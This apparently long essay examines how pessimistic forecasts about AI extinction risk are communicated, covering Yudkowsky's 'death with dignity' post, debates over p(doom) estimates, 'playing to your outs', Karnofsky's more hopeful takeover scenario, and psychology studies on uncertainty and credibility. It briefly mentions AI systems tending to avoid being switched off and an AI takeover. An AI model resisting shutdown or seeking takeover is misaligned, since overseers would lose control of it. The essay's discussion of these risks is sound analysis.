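Yudkowsky said that he had tried not to alarm people and that this had not helped much, which is weak evidence for speaking frankly. AI companies went on building more powerful systems while he held back, but nobody knows what they would have done if he had spoken more freely. The same reasoning would count against frankness, since MIRI has openly asked for a halt for more than three years without getting one. He added that there were "no plans left" for other people's panic to disrupt. This was reasonable if he was right about the odds, but it stopped being true once MIRI began asking governments for an agreement that a public panic might help or wreck.

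### The same scrutiny for high and low estimates

Soon after the post appeared, Bensinger argued with a reader who said that MIRI's gloom had caused confusion and concern. Bensinger suspected the reader of wanting much higher standards for people who announce a high p(doom) than for people who announce a low one. He objected that both estimates are factual claims. He said that an ideal reasoner would by default be just as sceptical of somebody who seems optimistic, and that stricter rules for pessimists might lead people with worrying views to censor themselves.

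He was right that a one-sided rule would distort the debate. If only pessimists have to prove their case, the optimists' numbers will reach the public unchallenged, and the public will think the danger is smaller than the experts do. An estimate of 1% is also as confident as an estimate of 99%, since each implies odds of 99 to 1.

People have often predicted the end of the world and have always been wrong, which gives sceptics a good reason to start from a low probability. This is compatible with Bensinger's principle, because people can apply the same scrutiny to two claims and still find one less likely. Bleak numbers might also hurt people who hear them. An early commenter on the post, who valued its honesty, expected it to demotivate some readers and harm them psychologically. But false reassurance can also do harm if it leads people to neglect a real danger, and neither harm is evidence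 of which number is correct.

Bensinger's principle also applies to Yudkowsky. If high and low estimates of the risk deserve the same scrutiny, near-certainty of doom needs as much support as near-certainty of safety. The reader replied that he was complaining that Yudkowsky and perhaps others had announced an extreme probability without explaining their reasoning or what had changed their minds, and that he had not asked for a higher standard. Bensinger pointed to the long chat logs that MIRI had published to provide that explanation, and admitted a tension between explaining more and being easy to read.

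Although the post defended plain speech, it also never stated the odds, and its answer to Q6 was a joke. Another early reader doubted that "candid" was the right word for the post without some qualification, because it had taken them a long time to work out whether it gave Yudkowsky's true thoughts or his guess about what he might think in the future.

### Near-certainty and other experts

Someone who states the odds plainly should also say how sure they are and who disagrees. Estimates vary widely. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, thinks it is effectively zero (Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*).

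Field also cited the largest survey of AI researchers, in which the research project AI Impacts questioned thousands of authors from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Roughly 40% of them put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%. The other 60% or so put it at 10% or less, so the median answer was at most 10%. The odds at 99.5%, the figure a reporter attributed to Yudkowsky, are about 1,800 times the odds at 10%. The survey is a few years old, and Field warned that views in this area change quickly.

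For his own survey, Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 replied. He asked whether they agreed with statements about AI risk, not for probabilities. Of those who replied, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements, a sensible position that a p(doom) figure tends to obscure. People who care about AI safety may be more likely to reply to a survey about it, so the true level of concern could be lower.

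Defenders of near-certainty can answer that many of these experts don't know the arguments. In Field's survey, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off. The least concerned were also the least familiar with such ideas. But people who are already worried have more reason to learn the vocabulary, so their worry may explain their familiarity. The sample may also have skewed the result, because most of its safety researchers came from one fellowship programme that Field also attended. A pessimist can honestly argue that the other experts are mistaken, but can't honestly omit their views.

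Soares sometimes makes it easy to overlook the researchers who think the danger is smaller. In his 2025 essay for MIRI, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he advised readers to speak with authority. If someone is dismissive, he suggested asking what they know that the Nobel laureates, the heads of AI laboratories and the most cited researchers don't. This is a fair reply to somebody who thinks there is no danger at all, but it doesn't support an estimate of 99%, which most of the researchers that AI Impacts surveyed would reject.

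In the discussion under *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares argued that people who had spent years debating whether the risk was 25% or 90% tended to sound "wobbly" when an official asked them about it, although both sides thought the companies were behaving recklessly. He wanted them to begin with what they agreed on. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, favoured stating concerns plainly, but he thought it was usually a mistake to treat a claim as obvious when the listener might not find it so. Soares agreed that nobody should pretend to find something obvious.

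Another participant in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, who took the 25% view, could not honestly say "this is ridiculous and should stop" without adding what kind of stop they meant, because they thought a movement to stop AI could make many possible futures much worse. They compared it to Iranian leftists saying that the Shah's regime was ridiculous and should end. The leftists were right in a sense, but the regime could end in very different ways. Soares's advice is easier to follow for someone who expects nearly every outcome without a halt to be fatal than for someone at 25%, who has to give a longer and less rousing answer to be candid.

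### Does candour pay?

Soares's essay also claims that frankness works. He describes a dinner where he encouraged people concerned about AI to speak their minds in front of an elected official. The boldest of them suggested that future AIs might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that he was worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, and thought this could start in as little as three years.

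Soares's main evidence was the praise the book received before publication. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. Almost everyone they reached through a distant personal connection also responded well. But few of the celebrities they emailed out of the blue replied, and most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. This account is Soares's own, and he admitted that the table they had tried to keep of their attempts had "devolved into chaos".

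These endorsements show that a blunt book can win over some serious people, which many of Soares's colleagues had doubted. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who gave the qualified statement, was sceptical that AI was on course to cause human extinction but still thought the book's proposals deserved serious consideration. The endorsements do not show that the book did better than a milder one would have, because there was no milder book to compare it with. One participant in the discussion thought opinion in Washington had moved almost entirely because AI had improved. The book's warning was also conditional and came with a remedy, so its reception is poor evidence about hopeless messages.

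Soares and a friend had already disagreed about a similar case. The friend had helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. When the governor vetoed the bill, the friend thought this proved Soares wrong, because even a mild bill had been slightly too controversial. Soares thought politicians had mistaken it for ordinary regulation of a new industry because nobody had told them what it was for. He conceded that the evidence fitted both views. He also recalled telling the drafters that a franker bill would be less likely to pass but would do more for the public conversation, though he warned that this could be hindsight.

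Experiments on other subjects show the benefits and drawbacks of openness more clearly. For *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) gave more than 13,000 people in the United States and Denmark either vague information about a vaccine or a clear account of its good or bad features. Clear statements about drawbacks made people less willing to take the vaccine but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing, and it lowered trust and led more people to endorse conspiracy theories. The researchers still prefer openness because the authorities will need the public's trust in the next health crisis, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*.

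The drawbacks in the experiment were those of the remedy, so the nearest equivalent for AI is MIRI's admission in 2024 that its policy efforts seemed very unlikely to save anyone. If people react in the same way, MIRI would lose some supporters and gain some trust by telling the public this. That trust would be valuable if, as Yudkowsky argued, people will one day need to act together quickly. The experiment is much weaker evidence of how people react to frightening statements about the threat itself.

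van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested whether people trust a number less when the speaker admits that it is uncertain. In four online experiments with 4,249 participants, some read a plain figure, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Others read the figure with a numerical range, or with a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and that it could be somewhat higher or lower. They measured effects in standard deviations (*d*), and pooled the results:

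| What readers saw | Fall in trust in the number (*d*) | Fall in trust in the source (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Figure with a numerical range | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Figure with a verbal hedge | 0.55 | 0.21 |

Giving a numerical range had no statistically significant effect on trust in the source. In a follow-up test on the BBC News website, 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Those who saw the rate as an estimated 3.9%, "between 3.7% and 4.1%", thought it less certain than those who saw only the plain figure, but trusted the number and the statisticians just as much. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 participants.

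These results give Soares some support, because vague hedging did reduce trust. But they also suggest that giving a numerical range is a better remedy than leaving the uncertainty out. "I think it's between 25% and 90%" would probably do less harm to a speaker's credibility than "nobody really knows, and it could be higher or lower". The experiments, though, used official statistics about the present, with fairly narrow ranges. The risk of extinction can't be measured the way unemployment can, and people might see a range as wide as 25% to 90% as an admission of ignorance.

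Stating a range may also protect a speaker who turns out to be wrong. In December 2020, Stedtnitz et al. gave some of their 2,165 participants figures for the safety and effectiveness of a hypothetical vaccine, and gave others the same figures with a range. The range did not reduce belief in the figures or willingness to take the vaccine. When the results later turned out worse than expected but within the range, people who had seen the range kept more of their confidence. Similarly, some good news need not embarrass a forecaster who gave survival a 30% chance, but it is more likely to embarrass one who called survival unattainable.

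Admitting uncertainty does not always help. The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) describes a study of wording that the CDC, the US health agency, changed in 2025. Small shifts towards uncertainty had a considerable effect on attitudes to vaccination. LISAvienna, a Viennese life-sciences organisation, reported that the message also lowered trust in the CDC, and that the researchers wanted health agencies to match such changes carefully to the evidence. Exaggerating doubt misleads people just as exaggerating confidence does, so an AI researcher who privately puts the odds of catastrophe at 95% would not be more honest if they said "perhaps".

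### Candour and the choice of frame

Honesty required Yudkowsky to say that he thought humanity would almost certainly die, but he could have said so without the phrase "death with dignity", the 1 April date or the mock announcement of a new strategy. A colleague who defended him in the comments said he wouldn't recommend the framing to everyone doing good work on the problem, because people's minds work very differently. MIRI later dropped the phrase but kept the forecast.

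Critics can therefore accept everything Yudkowsky said about lying and still object to the post. They say a person can be candid about the odds and still choose a frame that keeps people working. One commenter suggested replacing "dignity" with "heroism" throughout, which would leave the forecast and the log odds unchanged. The commenter expected this to do more good, though it might convey Yudkowsky's mood less accurately. Others prefer "playing to your outs", a card player's phrase for focusing on the situations where you can still win.

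The defenders worry that choosing words for their effect on morale leads to manipulation. A speaker who starts this way may go on to choose which facts to mention, and then which dangers, until the audience believes something the speaker doesn't. Soares thinks much of the policy world has already reached this point. In his view, people who are afraid of extinction talk about bioterrorism instead because they think it will go over better, and this does more harm than good.

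But Yudkowsky cannot object to all framing, because he chose the word "dignity" for its effect on people's feelings. Soares's talk of cowardice is also narrower than it sounds. He explained that he was referring to the content of what people say, not their tone, and acknowledged that apparent arrogance can cause a backlash.

A frame matters when it changes what listeners believe about the danger. Readers given the same odds will believe the same things whether they are told to be heroic or dignified. But an official who hears only about bioterrorism from someone preoccupied with superintelligence will be wrong about what the speaker fears, and probably about which laws would help.

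Tone can mislead people too, even when every sentence is true. If a speaker is cheerful about a 1% chance of survival, listeners may well remember a higher number. A bleak tone can also make things seem worse than the speaker thinks. A reader who knew only the title of the 2022 post would not have guessed that most of the MIRI researchers who answered Bensinger's survey gave humanity roughly a one in three chance.

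## The case that hopelessness makes people give up

A sincere and correctly understood bleak forecast can still do harm if the people who believe it stop working on the problem. Yudkowsky saw this danger and spent much of the 2022 post trying to keep people going, but his critics thought he had made things worse. They usually describe the harm as psychological, with people losing hope, becoming depressed and drifting away. Another version of the worry follows from Yudkowsky's own arithmetic and applies even to people who don't become depressed.

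### Less survival for the same work

Call humanity's chance of survival *p*, and suppose that somebody's work raises the log odds by a small amount δ. The chance itself then rises by about *p*(1 − *p*)δ, because *p*(1 − *p*) is the slope of the logistic curve at that point. (This δ is in natural-logarithm units, and one bit is about 0.69 of them.) The slope is 0.25 at a 50% chance of survival and 0.0099 at a 1% chance, so the same work buys about 25 times less survival at 1% than at 50%. A project worth a tenth of a bit would add the following:

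| Chance of survival before the project | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.007 |
| 1% | 0.07 |
| 10% | 0.64 |
| 30% | 1.48 |
| 50% | 1.73 |
| 90% | 0.61 |
| 99% | 0.07 |

Work on alignment competes with other things, such as time with family or giving to a charity that prevents malaria, and their value doesn't fall 25-fold when humanity's odds fall. A good summer is worth as much, and probably more, to someone who expects few others. So if Yudkowsky persuades a researcher to lower their estimate of humanity's chances from 50% to 1%, and the researcher then works less on alignment, they may have understood him correctly.

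Yudkowsky applied this reasoning to himself in Q1, when he said he was trying a little less hard. But he was also partly burned out, so we can't tell from his case how much of the slowdown came from the arithmetic.

By the same calculation, an optimist who thinks humanity has a 99% chance of survival gains as little from the project as a pessimist who thinks it has a 1% chance. The people with the most reason to work on it are those who think survival could go either way.

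It also leaves out the stakes. Suppose, for illustration, that a year of somebody's work adds a thousandth of a bit. At a 1% chance of survival, that year raises the chance by about seven in a million, or roughly 55,000 expected lives in a world of eight billion people. At 50%, it would be about 1.4 million. Someone who counts every life equally should keep working in both cases, because very few other jobs save 55,000 people a year. But someone who mainly wants to see their own children grow up could reasonably decide to spend the year with them rather than work for seven chances in a million.

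Secular Solstice's *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a text for a winter celebration popular in Yudkowsky's circle, makes a similar point about small probabilities. Wearing a seatbelt is a good idea even though the chance of a serious crash on a short car journey is roughly one in a hundred million. But a research career takes decades, far longer than the two seconds it takes to put on a seatbelt.

The 25-fold drop also depends on the researcher being sure of the odds. Suppose they are 90% confident that the chance of survival is 1%, but think there is a 10% chance that they have misjudged the problem and the true figure is 50%. The average slope is then 0.034, more than three times the slope at a definite 1%, and nearly three-quarters of it comes from the possibility that they are wrong. One commenter on the post made a similar point without the numbers, that it makes sense to favour work that would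 help if the gloomy picture is mistaken. This differs from the wishful planning that Yudkowsky attacked in Q2, because the hopeful possibility is given only a 10% weight. The incentive to give up is therefore strongest for people who are certain as well as pessimistic, and the phrase "survival is unattainable" suggests certainty.

Counting in bits can at least help people with different odds work together. Paul Christiano, whose research Yudkowsky had dismissed in the post, disagreed with most of its factual claims and disliked most of its wording, but he liked its use of log odds. He imagined a spectacular research success that cut his own estimate of the risk from 20% to 10%, and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. Christiano would think the risk had halved and Yudkowsky would think it had barely moved, but both would count it as a gain of about one bit, so they could agree that the research was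 worth doing.

Another commenter compared them to two plane crash survivors swimming west toward shore. The optimist thinks the shore is just over the horizon and the pessimist thinks it is a thousand miles away. They agree about how far they have swum and which way to go, but they may disagree about whether to swim all night, because the pessimist has a decent case for floating and looking at the stars instead.

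### The first readers

The top commenter on the post said that, whatever the odds and whatever the best course of action, they could hardly describe their aim as helping humanity to die with dignity, because emotionally that was "tantamount to giving up". They wanted a fantastic future and didn't expect to work nearly as hard for dignity. If humanity survived, they also didn't want to look back and see that they had ever adopted such a goal.

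Some readers were distressed. One wrote that they couldn't face the forecast without feeling terrible and were going drinking. Another said that the post had brought them to tears, and guessed that such thoughts hurt 10% to 40% of AI researchers "pretty badly", but offered no data and admitted that they didn't know much about how researchers felt. A climate activist with more experience to draw on later commented that despair had paralysed so many people in their movement that it was becoming a primary threat to the work. The activist added that the movement had since become much better at preventing burnout, and had found that people did not need optimism to keep acting.

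Other readers reacted the opposite way. One said the post, together with a technical report whose strategy they found unworkable, had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment themselves. They set aside four days that month to see whether they could make progress, and expected it to remain a hobby. Another decided that they couldn't leave the problem to the experts. A third found the thought of dying soon motivating, and said that looking for a way to prevent the catastrophe could be more worthwhile than a high-paid job.

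These comments show that the post discouraged some readers and motivated others, but not how many of each. The readers who announced plans had not yet carried them out. Readers who quietly gave up had little reason to comment, so a discussion thread will tend to make resignation look rarer than it is.

The complaints also concerned different things. A reader who recoiled from the post might think that Yudkowsky had the odds wrong, and if he did, he should change his forecast. Another might accept the odds but think that "death with dignity" was a bad way to talk about them. If it was, Yudkowsky could keep the forecast and drop the phrase, as MIRI later did. A third might think that the phrase helped some people and hurt others, depending on their temperament. In that case nobody has to drop anything, but people should be careful about whom they recommend the post to.

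### Playing to your outs

In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), Jeffrey Ladish objected only to the phrase "die with dignity". He accepted for the sake of argument that humanity was very likely doomed and that people should try to raise the log odds of survival. But he found the phrase demotivating and depressing, and thought people would still associate it with terminally ill patients, whatever technical definition it had.

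He took his alternative from a conversation with two friends about *Magic: The Gathering*, a card game in which players draw from shuffled decks. An "out" is a card that could still save a losing player. Players who are far behind should work out what their outs are and play as though one will come, because limiting the damage, though tempting, almost always leads to a slower defeat. If two of the 40 cards left in the deck are outs, setting up for them gives the player a 5% chance on the next draw, whereas sensible defence may give them none.

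Ladish thought that his strategy and Yudkowsky's were identical and differed only in connotation. His own framing made him picture a careful, engaged card player, while Yudkowsky's made him picture a patient who is at peace but no longer fighting. He objected to Yudkowsky's advice not to get one's hopes up, because thinking about the future he wanted got him out of bed in the morning. He saw no contradiction between hope and long odds, since the card player knows they will probably lose and still looks for a way to win until the game is over.

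He admitted that his own phrase might encourage people to bet on a convenient assumption. He answered that a plan for survival probably needs several things to go right, so it is legitimate to work on one of them even if the rest look unlikely, but not to pretend that a hopeless scheme will work. He also denied that playing to one's outs justifies crazy or violent plans, because such plans hardly ever work.

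Readers challenged him on these points in the comments on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. One pointed out that *Magic* players know what is in their decks, but nobody knows all of humanity's outs, so a person playing to the outs they can think of may wreck others they never noticed. Another said that the phrase hides the harm an action might do. A drastic action that improves humanity's chances by 2% might be worth a great deal of suffering, while one that improves them by 0.02% might not, but a player whose only aim is to win would take either. A third expected that a hundred people playing to their outs without shared leadership would work at cross-purposes.

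Ladish conceded that he knew of no outs at the time. He was working on things an out might require and hoping somebody would find one, which sounds very like Yudkowsky's 2021 advice to prepare for an unknown miracle. He still thought that too few people were trying to come up with good plans, and that this was a bigger problem than people coming up with dangerous ones. As evidence, he said a leading alignment researcher had told him the day before that Yudkowsky's constant message that "all your plans will fail" had hurt their motivation. Ladish was fairly sure the effect was real but unsure of its size. This is second-hand evidence about one person, though that person belonged to the small group whose work the post was supposed to sustain. The researcher was also complaining about the forecast, which a new slogan would not change.

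### In defence of dignity

Yudkowsky told his readers to keep fighting, and under his definition giving up earns no dignity. His defenders add that he wrote for people who were already close to despair. *MIRI’s “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds*, a short explanation on LessWrong, begins with someone who cares about survival but thinks nothing they can do has a decent chance of securing it. Such people often do nothing to help, and instead lie in bed or spend a tech salary on short-term pleasures.

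According to this explanation, they have three ways out. They can change their psychology, which would be ideal but is very hard. They can convince themselves that something they do will probably work. Or they can keep their beliefs and change their goal from surviving to raising the odds of survival, much as soldiers in a hopeless battle resolve to fight to the last breath without pretending that a miracle is coming. Yudkowsky chose the new goal because beliefs are connected, so one comforting falsehood leads to others. People who persuade themselves that their project will probably save the world may go on to misjudge how AI is developing and make silly decisions.

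A commenter in the Ladish discussion described another advantage of judging plans by their dignity. When two plans both seem to leave humanity with no chance, people's estimates of success are too crude to help them choose. They may still be able to see that one plan is saner and more serious, and choose it for that reason.

These arguments are good ones for readers who already shared Yudkowsky's odds. But if the post convinced a reader who started at 50%, it cut the value of their work by a factor of about 25 and then offered them a way of coping with the loss. The defenders and the critics could both be right, because the defenders are describing how the frame might affect people who already believe the forecast, while the critics are often describing how the forecast affects people who didn't believe it before.

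### Success without dignity

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, disputed the odds in 2023. He thought that humanity had more than a 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even in a future with minimal dignity, in which the groups working on the danger hardly grew and had no surprising insights. He insisted that this was no reason to relax, because humanity is not stuck at the flat bottom of the logistic curve and extra effort therefore matters a great deal. The table supports him, because a tenth of a bit adds about nine times as much to the chance of survival at 10% as at 1%.

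Karnofsky's hopeful scenario starts with AI systems that are roughly as capable as people. He thought aligning these might be extremely hard, but might also be easy. Developers could train some systems to find faults in others, test systems harshly for bad behaviour, and train them partly on their own internal states. If that worked, safe systems might come to outnumber dangerous ones. The safe systems could then research how to align their successors, or help demonstrate the danger so convincingly that governments would impose strict controls.

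Karnofsky considered the most common reasons for thinking this hopeless: that AI might become far more capable than its supervisors too quickly, that even human-level systems might almost inevitably develop dangerous aims, and that a few bad systems might do fatal damage despite many good ones. He thought each was plausible but less than 50% likely. But if each had a 40% chance of being true, independently of the others, there would be a 78% chance that at least one was. This is compatible with his view, because he claimed only a better than 10% chance of success. He admitted that many people would find his picture vague and wishful.

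He also argued that successful human efforts usually look terrible from close up. He gave the eradication of smallpox as an example, and wrote that a bed net with large holes may still keep somebody from getting malaria. Yudkowsky expected alignment to resemble rocketry, in which one flaw is enough to cause failure. Much of their disagreement about the odds is about which comparison is better.

Karnofsky also thought that the forecast affects which work people choose. Those who believe that only a miracle can save humanity tend to think that little matters except gaining time and finding brilliant researchers. Karnofsky thought ordinary things would help too, such as communicating clearly and having a good reputation with regulators and the public. He suspected that some people liked the gloomier view because it excused them from this unpleasant work. If he is right, hopelessness can lead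 researchers to neglect most of the useful work even while they work as hard as ever. For his own morale, he wrote, it was nice not to think humanity was doomed, but not a very big deal.

By 2026, it was possible to be more optimistic than Yudkowsky about the difficulty of alignment and still be worried. *How Hard a Problem Is Alignment* describes becoming less worried over the previous five years, mainly because of the properties of large language models, and argues that alignment is probably less hard than the Apollo programme. It also offers a guess that researchers had done 10% to 20% of the work and were not on track to finish in time, and therefore calls for more than doubling the field's rate of growth. Whether or not that estimate is right, it gives people a reason to join the work that "survival is unattainable" does not.

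### Different temperaments

Ladish was very confident that Yudkowsky's phrase "dying with dignity" was counterproductive for him, somewhat confident that his own phrase, "playing to your outs", was useful for people like him, and not very confident that it was a better phrase in general. Some readers preferred Yudkowsky's. One argued that survival would probably depend on people seizing an unexpected chance at the last moment, and that those who had already come to terms with death would be less likely to panic.

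Rob Bensinger suggested that the same person might need different attitudes at different times. He went through a period of mourning and acceptance in October 2017, when DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play the board game Go. He thought this had been important for him, but he did not want to stay in that state of mind hour by hour while he worked. He expected that many people who had absorbed the post's warnings against self-deception would do better daily work if they thought about their outs.

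Yudkowsky doubts that his way of coping can help other people much. In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, he says that when journalists ask how he copes with the end of the world, he usually mentions a great distaste for drama and remembering that it's not about him. He suspected that a more precise answer might not help, but wrote one because a colleague thought he should. This fits the idea that the frame suits only some temperaments, and it is a little awkward for the 2022 post, which recommended an emotional stance to a whole community.

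*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* treats such differences as no problem, because people who find the mindset harmful won't use it. That may be true of the mindset, but readers can't believe the forecast for an hour and then simply stop. People who have slowly lost their motivation also may not know what caused it.

### What evidence would help

An experiment could distinguish between most of these claims. Researchers could recruit people who are considering work on AI safety and give them the same technical briefing. They would tell some that humanity's chance of survival is 1% and others that it is 50%. They would also vary whether they described the task as dying with dignity, as playing to one's outs, or in neutral words. Some weeks later they would measure the effort people had made, such as hours worked.

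If Ladish is right about the phrase, people given the same odds would work harder under his description than under Yudkowsky's. If temperament is what matters, the two descriptions might work equally well on average even though some people did much better with one of them, and asking about temperament beforehand would predict which. If people worked hard under both descriptions when told the odds were 50% but not when told they were 1%, the low odds would be discouraging them and a new phrase would not help.

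The experimenters could also keep the odds at 1% and vary how much they tell people their work would add. People who are following the incentives should do more when the gain is larger, while people who are disheartened would probably do little either way. Better information about what their work achieves could get the first group working again but might do nothing for the second.

Yudkowsky's defenders would rightly ask about the quality of the work too, because they think hope based on self-deception leads to bad plans. Independent reviewers would therefore have to judge each group's plans without knowing which description its members had read. Otherwise the group that worked the longest hours would look the most successful, even if its plan could never work.

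None of these results would be evidence about whether the odds are right. A forecast that makes everybody give up could still be true, and checking it requires evidence about AI itself, such as whether the methods that make today's systems behave well keep working on more capable ones.

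## The case that near-certainty makes people stop believing

People who give up after hearing a hopeless forecast must first have believed it. Others decide that the forecast is exaggerated or that the forecaster is a crank, and stop listening. Critics say a warning with no way out may strike people as too unfair to be true, a speaker who sounds certain may look overconfident, and the message resembles many earlier prophecies that failed.

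### Too unfair to be true

People who believe in a just world think that the world is broadly fair and that people get what they deserve. News that blameless people are about to suffer terribly conflicts with this belief, and one way to resolve the conflict is to decide that the news is wrong. Feinberg and Willer (2011), in *Apocalypse Soon?*, tested whether people respond to warnings about global warming this way.

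In the first study, researchers measured how strongly 97 students at the University of California, Berkeley, believed that the world is just. The students then read a news article that opened with the same facts about climate change but ended with apocalyptic consequences for half of them and possible solutions for the other half. Among students who believed strongly in a just world, the apocalyptic ending increased scepticism about climate change and the hopeful one reduced it. Students with a weak belief showed no such pattern.

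The second study, which Kaplan describes in *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, had 45 online participants from 15 American cities. They began with a word puzzle designed to briefly strengthen or weaken their belief in a just world. Half unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the rest unscrambled sentences such as "Often, justice will not prevail". Participants then rated their climate scepticism before and after watching two videos by the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group. In one video a train speeds towards a small girl, and in the other anxious children imitate a ticking clock while describing the devastation to come. People who had unscrambled the reassuring sentences ended up 29% more sceptical than the others and 21% less willing to reduce their carbon footprint.

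Only the first study compared a hopeless message with a hopeful one. Everyone in the second watched the same frightening videos, so it can't show that milder ones would have worked better. Both studies were also small. With 22 or 23 people in each group, an experiment will usually miss any difference smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations, which is already a large effect for a word puzzle. Ten years later, the original researchers and two colleagues called the studies underpowered and proposed several replications with 6,860 participants in all (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021, *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*). The 2011 finding rests on 142 people, so it is safer to treat it as a plausible hypothesis than as an established fact.

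If the hypothesis is right, it applies to AI at least as well as to climate change. Feinberg suspected that warnings about children seem especially unfair because children did not cause global warming. Nearly everyone on Earth likewise had no part in building AI. The 2022 post, which called survival unattainable, was like the article with the apocalyptic ending. MIRI's later message offers a solution, but MIRI thinks governments will probably not adopt it. Feinberg and Willer didn't test a message like that, and it isn't obvious that someone who needs to believe the world is fair would find it much easier to accept than a hopeless one.

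The audience also matters. Keith Gaby of the Environmental Defense Fund told Kaplan that strong messages can activate people who already agree, and that he would consider the findings more carefully if he were trying to convert sceptics. Yudkowsky could have made the same argument for his 2022 post, which he wrote for LessWrong, but not for the Bankless interviews, whose listeners had come to hear about ChatGPT.

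### Confidence that looks unjustified

A speaker is well calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right, so that about nine in ten of the things they call 90% likely turn out to be true. Listeners seem to care about calibration. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007), 103 participants judged two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident, one confidently and one hesitantly. At first they found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they had been doing earlier that day, they found the hesitant witness more credible.

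Both witnesses to the accident had made the same mistake about an unrelated matter. It hurt the confident witness's credibility more because it suggested that their confidence was a poor guide to what they knew. The researchers, quoted by the British Psychological Society, advised expressing an appropriate degree of confidence, or "the thirteenth stroke of the clock will cast the other twelve in doubt". In later work, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded that a source's credibility depends on whether their beliefs were justified.

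Nobody can check a forecast of extinction the way the participants checked the witnesses. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock held expert forecasters accountable by tying each forecast to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford calls this "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is that all humans will die. MIRI's present claim is even harder to check, because it is about what will happen if somebody builds superintelligence and can't be scored until somebody does.

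Listeners will therefore judge the forecaster on claims they can check, such as dates, the abilities of the next model or what governments will do. These claims correspond to what the witness was doing that morning. One such claim was Yudkowsky's assumption in 2023 that a halt had no popular support, which he admitted fairly quickly might have been wrong. The experiment suggests that a speaker loses more credibility from a mistake like this after sounding certain about everything. A forecaster who wanted to build a track record could also predict smaller disasters. Harford describes a project involving Tetlock in which AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause losses from a billion pounds upwards. Losses of that size would be visible within a few years and might be evidence about the larger risk.

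The AI warnings that reached the most people in September 2026 fell well short of certainty. Jacob Coxon wrote that AI "could" kill everyone, and his former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Hinton then called that figure "not unreasonable", but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. The episode shows that a warning can get attention without a 99% figure. It is poor evidence that modest numbers persuade better, because Harford couldn't tell why this warning drew such a strong reaction and guessed that the timing might explain it.

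A lower estimate of the risk won't satisfy everyone, though. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times, in *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), that predictions are guesses coloured by what people want. She thinks the estimates vary so widely because "we are clueless". If she is right, 10% is no better justified than 99%, and people who agree with her will probably distrust anyone who offers a figure.

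### Earlier prophecies

Many people dismiss the warning without considering the evidence about AI, because they think they have heard it before. *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026) lists the ways people in living memory have expected technology to destroy civilisation: nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation, global warming and now AI. Civilisation is still here, and the demand for such apocalypses seems to be "much greater than the supply". The writer grants that people should evaluate the reasoning behind each prediction separately. But so many predictions have spread in such similar ways that the writer suspects a common pattern, whatever the merits of any one of them.

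According to Palladium, popular fear that technology would end civilisation appeared suddenly after the First World War, not with the steam engine or the railway. Writers everywhere began to expect that increasingly destructive weapons would end civilisation. Some correctly foresaw the bombing of cities, though they overestimated what it would achieve. They usually said people could still prevent the end of civilisation by changing their ways, and their warnings drew in statesmen as well as the public. The League of Nations and the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the building of warships, came out of that movement. Sceptics can point to the failed prophecies in this history, but it also supports defenders of conditional warnings, because this movement influenced governments.

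In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues extrapolated population growth and wrongly predicted that humanity would crush itself to death on Friday 13 November 2026. Researchers marked the day with a conference in Vienna, where many laughed at the forecast and then discussed whether warnings of catastrophe help to prevent it, according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026).

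The list of failed warnings grows longer when people add every AI scare to it. In Perfil's *El fin del mundo, otra vez*, an Argentine columnist answers Coxon with a series of earlier ones. Newspapers reported in 2017 that Facebook had shut down two programs that invented their own language, OpenAI held back a text generator in 2019 because it might flood the internet with fake news, and a Google engineer claimed in 2022 that a chatbot was conscious. None of these was a forecast of extinction, and the first was mostly the work of journalists. But a reader who vaguely remembers them will probably group the new warning with them and dismiss it.

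Making the warning conditional may not stop people from disbelieving it. A New York Times essay, summarised in Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică*, argued that someone who draws a rising line and calls it humanity's possible fate sounds like a prophet, even if their aim is to avoid that fate. People then see them as a madman running ahead of the crowd. The title of MIRI's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is conditional, but readers can easily remember only the second half.

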